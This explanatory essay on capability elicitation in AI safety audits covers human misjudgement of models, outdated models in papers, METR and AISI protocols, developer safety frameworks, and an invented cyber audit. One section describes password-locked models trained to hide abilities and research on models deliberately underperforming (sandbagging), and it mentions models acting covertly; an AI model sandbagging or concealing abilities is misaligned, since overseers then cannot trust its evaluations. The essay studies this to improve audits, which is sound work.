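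For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They sensibly assumed that knowing about a television comedy has little to do with arithmetic. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on these responses to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and in 32% after a right one. The difficulty of the questions also mattered. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colours would hardly affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would make them doubt that the model being judged could do chemistry.

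That inference works well for people because their abilities tend to go together. Suppose 1% of people who know calculus would get an easy sum wrong, compared with 30% of people who don't. If someone has a 50% chance of knowing calculus and gets the sum wrong, the chance falls to about 3%. But suppose a language model that can do calculus still gets 20% of such sums wrong, perhaps because of how it splits numbers into tokens. The same mistake then lowers the chance that the model can do calculus only from 50% to 40%. Anyone who judges the model as they would a person will underestimate it badly. Hofstadter made a similar inference from GPT-3's answers to nonsense questions.

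The inference can also lead people to overestimate a system. Llama-2-70B correctly worked out an economic quantity, which made participants more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. Similarly, someone who hears that GPT-4 passed the bar exam may expect it to have the other skills of people who pass.

Vafa and colleagues estimated how well eight models would perform if people used each one only for questions they expected it to answer correctly. GPT-4 ranked first for users who accepted a 50% chance of a correct answer but last for users who required 99%, because its good answers had made people too confident about its other answers. The differences at 99% were tiny, though. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392.

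The participants were paid volunteers on a survey website and were not told which model they were judging. The study shows how people in general reason about language models, but experts may do better, especially after months of practice with one model. Participants also saw only one answer before revising each estimate, whereas experts usually base their opinions on many.

### Old and weaker models

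Experts who underestimate current AI systems may be accurately describing last year's model, or the free version of this year's. There is little evidence on how often this happens. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that many researchers hadn't kept up with what public models could do, but the surveys included no questions about which models the researchers had used or when.

There is better evidence about which models researchers test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models in each paper with the best one available to the public at the time of the test. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. Some papers tested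 a smaller version of a model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the full version was already available.

The true gap is probably smaller. Most papers don't report their test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Their authors may have been more careful than most, or the estimated dates for the other papers may have been too late. Either way, the typical test used a model that was behind the best.

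Readers underestimate current AI systems when they apply to them results that were accurate for older models, and the papers often encourage this. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of the full articles on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on.

Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example with nine features of a test, including the age of the model, its tools and its prompt. If each feature preserves 90% of the model's performance, all nine together preserve only about 39% (0.9⁹). They caution that the real effects are not independent. For instance, a model with more time to reason may manage without a tool.

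Their study suggests that people who rely on published tests will tend to underestimate current AI, though it doesn't show that a better model would have changed any paper's conclusion. Overestimating current AI is possible but rare, because newer models are only occasionally worse at something, as the 2022 version of GPT-3 was at counting frogs on a log.

### When testers stop looking

Someone testing a model can always try another prompt or tool, or allow more time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore finds no clear point at which elicitation is complete. In practice, testers stop when they run out of time or money, or when the result looks about right to them.

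A tester who tried three setups and one who tried twenty may both report that the model could not do the task. The best-measured example of stopping too soon is AISI's small token budget, which hid much of what the same models could do with a larger one.

Outside evaluators are often short of time. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), this makes elicitation shallow and leaves evaluators with little confidence in their results. The EU's code of practice requires companies to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. Even that may not solve the problem, because the developer can change the model substantially during those days, and the evaluators may then have tested something quite different from what the public gets.

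A lack of time or money leads only to underestimates, but motives can also lead to overestimates. Marcus and Davis wanted to show where GPT-3 failed, so they discarded prompts that had worked. A company that hopes to release a model has little to gain from spending another month looking for dangerous abilities. The same company may look much harder for impressive results to advertise and then choose a flattering comparison, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's bar exam score.

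### Abilities that training has hidden

A model's training sometimes makes an ability hard to find. Refusals are the most familiar example, and they may have lowered some students' scores in OpenAI's biology trial. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who did the same would have underestimated those models. Researchers have also shown in controlled experiments that training or instructions can lead a model to underperform deliberately on a test.

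Natural cases are difficult to study because nobody knows how well the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities themselves. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't.
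2. Try to recover the ability without using the password.
3. Compare the result with the model's score when it does get the password.

On programming and mathematics problems, further training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the skill must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of code. Training on one subject also restored the model's ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

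When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's often incorrect solutions as examples, they recovered only part of the ability, however many examples they used. That is a problem for people testing a model that may be better than they are, because nobody can write good enough examples.

They then tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to tell whether an answer is correct. It often worked for programming, where the locked model sometimes wrote a correct program that the training could reward. It made much less progress in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and so hardly ever found a correct solution.

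Greenblatt and colleagues did not design these models to resist clever prompts, so the models are a poor test of what prompting can recover. A later experiment shows that how much prompting recovers depends on how the ability was hidden. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that five worked examples in the prompt recovered more than fine-tuning did when the ability was behind a password, but less when a different kind of training had hidden it.

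A deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that is hidden naturally. A password is a simple switch, while a natural obstacle may depend on the context in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also usually trained the model to be good at the task before they locked it, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a related test on very small models that learned simple number puzzles, unlocking took two to four times as many examples when the password was part of the training from the start as when they added it afterwards.

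Further training also doesn't show what the model could do with a browser or a scaffold. Training on many examples may teach the model something new, and the tester would then overestimate what the original model could do.

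## What follows for safety audits

When a model fails every attempt at a dangerous task, testers can calculate how much of that could be bad luck, but not how the model would have done with a better prompt, more tools or a larger budget. A capability audit therefore also needs evidence about this elicitation gap.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and n independent attempts all fail. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which the run would be only 5% likely:

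p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is far below one in a trillion. So 100 failures provide almost no assurance against an attacker who can try 1,000 times. To be 95% confident that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing even one success, a tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

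Attempts at different tasks don't add up in this way. If a model fails ten times at each of ten tasks, the ten failures at any one task are still consistent with a 26% success rate on that task.

METR's (2024) example protocol for testing whether models can do harmful work on their own accounts for this kind of uncertainty. Suppose a company's safety argument depends on being 95% confident that a model scores below some threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold after one run of every task, the testers must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. They may keep rerunning the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold, but they must correct for stopping early, since each extra round is another chance to get a low score by luck.

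More attempts reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If a faulty program cuts off the end of the instructions, 10,000 failures by the model will lower the statistical upper limit on its success rate to 0.03%, but auditors still won't know how it would do with the full instructions.

### Deciding which failures count

In guidelines published alongside the protocol, METR (2024) proposed a way to find such faults. Testers first train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They then read its failed attempts and sort the causes:

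- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, cut-off instructions, and answers that the model submits unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or lose track of something it read earlier.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. A model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but on another task the same care might be essential.

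Testers do most of this work on development tasks, which they keep separate from the test tasks. They can stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important, as well as all spurious failures. On the test tasks, they still correct spurious failures but leave real failures uncorrected.

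Auditors can correct a spurious failure by fixing the fault and running the task again, or by counting the attempt as a success. Counting it as a success takes less work but can overstate what the model can do, because a model that refused might have failed if it had tried.

METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the testers tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks. If the total score falls after testers exclude or repeat faulty runs, they may be trying to make the model look weak. At the end, the testers must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one.

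METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, or tested whether failures fall into these groups, when it published these guidelines. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Testers can also run out of time. When METR examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, many failures still looked fixable at the end, and it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

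The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains how to tell whether a new prompt or scaffold has really improved a model's performance. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They guard against leakage of test material into the examples used for tuning, and against development tasks that differ too much from the test tasks. They also report methods that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

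These precautions matter because testers who try many prompts are likely to get some high scores by luck. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of tasks whatever the prompt, and testers try 100 prompts on the same 20 tasks. Each prompt has about a 4% chance of scoring 25% or more by luck, so at least one of them almost certainly will. Testers can remove this error by choosing the best prompt on development tasks and then scoring it once on new tasks.

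### Looking for what the setup missed

How much effort testers should put into eliciting a model's abilities depends on which attackers they are worried about. The UK AI Security Institute points out that attackers differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and how much computing power they have. Even an expensive audit may miss what a state programme could do with methods and specialists that no audit team has.

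METR suggests a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. For a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600 per attempt. AISI's 50-million-token attempts cost about $10 on average, so an attacker who would otherwise hire an expert could have good reason to spend far more than AISI did.

Plotting the score against the token budget shows whether a limit is holding the model back. This takes little extra work if the model doesn't know its limit, because testers can calculate the scores at smaller budgets from the same long runs. When METR did this in 2024, its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. In AISI's more recent tests, models were still improving at 100 times that budget. A flat curve shows only that more tokens won't help in that setup. More attempts with Meta's original prompt, for example, would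 not have given GPT-4 Turbo the gains it got from Naptime's tools.

Reading failed attempts can reveal missing tools, scoring errors and refusals that a total score doesn't show. The work grows with the number of attempts, and the UK AI Security Institute generates thousands of transcripts, according to its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). A trained model could do some of the first sorting, since METR expects that GPT-4 could learn to recognise spurious failures caused by a model's habits. But neither people nor models can easily tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

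Training a model further on a task can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. To do this, auditors need good solutions to train on and access to the model's weights or a training interface. The training may also teach the model something new, but that matters less if the company plans to publish the weights, because attackers could then train the model too.

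Testing a version of a model without refusal training shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Only the developer can easily supply such a version, and testers have to contain it securely. The result doesn't show how hard it is to get past the safeguards, so the safeguards need a separate test.

Outside testers bring ideas that the developer's staff may not have, as Palisade's contests showed, but what they can find depends on their access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked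 or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. Such a review can find gaps in a company's argument, but it can't discover that the company's testers used a poor scaffold unless the company describes the scaffold.

Retesting a model after release can reveal abilities that better tools have since made possible. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have sometimes brought out latent abilities long after a model's release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that would run light tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, after each stage of later training, and before giving a model new tools. The developer would also repeat the full assessment of its most capable public models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

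A company may use a model heavily before releasing it. Partly for this reason, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours regular assessments of a whole company over a single test at release, at least for the risk that models pursue goals of their own. Regular assessments still can't undo harm already done, and a company can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

### How large a margin

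Since no audit finds everything, a company can keep a safety margin between the ability it measures and the threshold it treats as dangerous. In METR's protocol, testers base the margin on how much they estimate the score could rise after the test with several months of further elicitation, or with more training if the company plans it. They then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. In 2024, METR measured the gain from its own improvements to GPT-4, partly to inform such estimates.

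METR offered one deliberately cautious rule: if a model's score corresponds to tasks that take a person less than an hour, the chance that using the model, releasing it or scaling it up fourfold would cause a catastrophe is unlikely to exceed 0.1%. METR did not say how large the margin should be or which score is dangerous.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for a fixed sixfold buffer of effective compute between a model and the next danger threshold, and for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Many of the low-compute techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had compute-equivalent gains above 20, so a single one could have exceeded the buffer on some tasks.

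Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. It explains in the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer a model needs. In an account of its first year under the policy, also from October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques such as chain of thought, or generating several answers and choosing the best.

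In 2024, Anthropic was leaving chain of thought out of some safety tests, even though the technique had roughly tripled some scores in 2022. The company judged that it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, but it began to track such omissions and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush.

### The developers' frameworks in late 2026

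METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as something developers' policies have in common, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make quite different commitments about it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's website. The policy does not prescribe an elicitation method or a numerical margin. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises to publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

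The policy requires a full outside review only in some cases, such as when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research leaves out information outsiders would need to judge the risk. Anthropic says it will choose reviewers who know how tests can mislead.

Tests are becoming less useful for judging whether a model has crossed that threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force. But it repeated a warning from its system cards (the documents it publishes about each model) for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Confidently ruling the threshold out, it said, was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report.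 Once a model passes nearly every task on a test, the test can't show how far the model is from a higher threshold.

The current threshold relies partly on other evidence. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automated research. Measuring progress inside a company avoids some of the problems of elicitation, but if Anthropic relies on what it has observed, it may recognise the change only after it has begun. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also says its assessment of misalignment is limited because models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes.

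In May 2026, OpenAI still described its April 2025 Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI planned to run cheap tests often and more rigorous investigations less often. But the framework leaves out the details of the capability tests, as the post points out, so outsiders can't tell from it how far above that lower bound OpenAI assumes a model's abilities might be.

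In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" cyber abilities at the framework's highest level, called Critical. OpenAI warned the public without waiting for Astra to demonstrate a Critical ability. This was sensible because test results are a lower bound on what a model can do, and a model may have a Critical ability that the tests did not reveal.

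Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk. According to Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, Google DeepMind added lower Tracked Capability Levels to the framework in April 2026 to give earlier warning. These lower levels provide a safety margin if they are far enough below the critical ones to cover the elicitation gap. Future AGI also reports that the framework sets a schedule for testing but commits the company to less in advance than Anthropic's policy does. That comparison is partly out of date, because Anthropic no longer sets fixed lists of safeguards for future levels of ability.

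### An invented audit

Imagine a company that wants to sell access to a new model but first needs to know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. The company and its results are invented, but the scoring follows METR's protocol, which sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at each level take four times as long as those at the level below. Testers average the success rates within each level, add the seven averages to get a total L, and convert it into a time horizon in hours:

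H = 4^L ÷ 60

The company treats an eight-hour horizon as dangerous. METR's example framework also uses eight hours, at 50% reliability, in a threshold for cyberattacks.

| Level | Time for a person | First setup | Improved setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 to 15 minutes | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 15 to 60 minutes | 60% | 85% |
| 3 | 1 to 4 hours | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 4 to 16 hours | 5% | 25% |
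| 5 | 16 to 64 hours | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 64 to 256 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Total (L) | | 2.85 | 3.70 |
| Horizon (H) | | 52 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The first result is below METR's one-hour limit, but that limit applies only if testers have followed the whole protocol, including elicitation. The testers therefore read 150 failed attempts on a separate set of development tasks. The model refused in 40 of them, ran out of tokens while still making progress in 35, and was given a broken tool in 15. The other 60 failed because of mistakes with no obvious fix.

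The company supplies a version without refusal training, and the testers repair the tool and raise the token limit. The horizon on the test tasks rises to 2.8 hours. If they had stopped at the first result and allowed only for chance, by adding 0.2 to L, they would have reported an upper limit of 1.1 hours.

They now estimate how much higher the score could go:

- Chance could account for another 0.2. At level 6, for example, the model failed all 30 attempts, which still allows a success rate of up to 9.5%.
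- A larger budget could add 0.3. L was still rising by 0.1 with each doubling of the token limit, and a well-funded attacker could afford three more doublings.
- Better scaffolds could add 0.4, which is how much outsiders improved the company's previous model in the six months after its release.

Together these raise L to 4.6, or a horizon of 9.8 hours, which is above the threshold.

The testers could run every task again to reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Sixteen times as many runs would cut it from 0.2 to 0.05, and the estimate would still be just under eight hours.

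The company limits how many tokens customers can use on a task unless they verify their identity. For unverified customers, this removes the 0.3 for a larger budget and lowers the estimate to 6.5 hours. The company releases the model on those terms and watches for people who open several accounts to get around the limit. It still bases its plans for protecting the weights on the 9.8-hour estimate, because a thief could use as many tokens as they liked.

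It also records a prediction that outsiders working at the tested budget will not raise L above 4.1, or about 4.9 hours, within six months. A higher result could show that the margin is too small. If someone achieves one after two months, the company will repeat the audit immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

### Objections to testing harder

Testers can always try another prompt, so METR asks only whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. Testers don't have to rule out the possibility that someone would find a strategy that worked very well after trying 100 of them. The safety margin has to cover that possibility. Its size depends on how much people improved earlier models, which may be a poor guide to how much they will improve the next one.

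Testing harder can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR lets testers exclude a task if they find specific evidence that the model had memorised the solution, but an unusually high score is not enough. Testers may change a task after a suspicious success only if they find a clear bug or if people now find the task much easier than before. These rules make it harder for a company to explain away a success than to correct a failure, which is reasonable in a safety test but makes overestimates more likely.

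Whether that is acceptable depends on the cost of each mistake. Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless model, and D the damage from releasing a dangerous one without restrictions. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the cheaper choice when:

p > C ÷ (C + D)

If D is 50 times C, the company should restrict the model once p exceeds about 2%. If D equals C, it should do so only once p exceeds 50%. Needless restrictions can do harm by keeping a model from security staff who would use it to find and fix flaws.

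Companies can also set a threshold too low. Anthropic planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards, and it made the threshold a prompt for further testing instead. METR likewise suggests that a company whose model reaches an early threshold should often pause and design better tests before paying for expensive protections. But it warns that a company under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wants.

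Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to real harm. METR had no rule it felt it could defend for converting scores into safeguards. In Active Site's trial, models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners no detectable advantage in completing the core laboratory tasks. AISI's simulated company network had no active defenders, so success there may not carry over to a defended network.

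This objection also applies to reassuring scores. METR's protocol covers harm that a model could do on its own, so it would not detect a model whose advice helps many more people create a pandemic. Measuring such help requires trials with people, which are slower. Active Site ran its eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026, while METR designed its protocol to take about a month. Companies now release models every few months, so they will often have to make decisions about a new model using its test scores and a trial of an older model.
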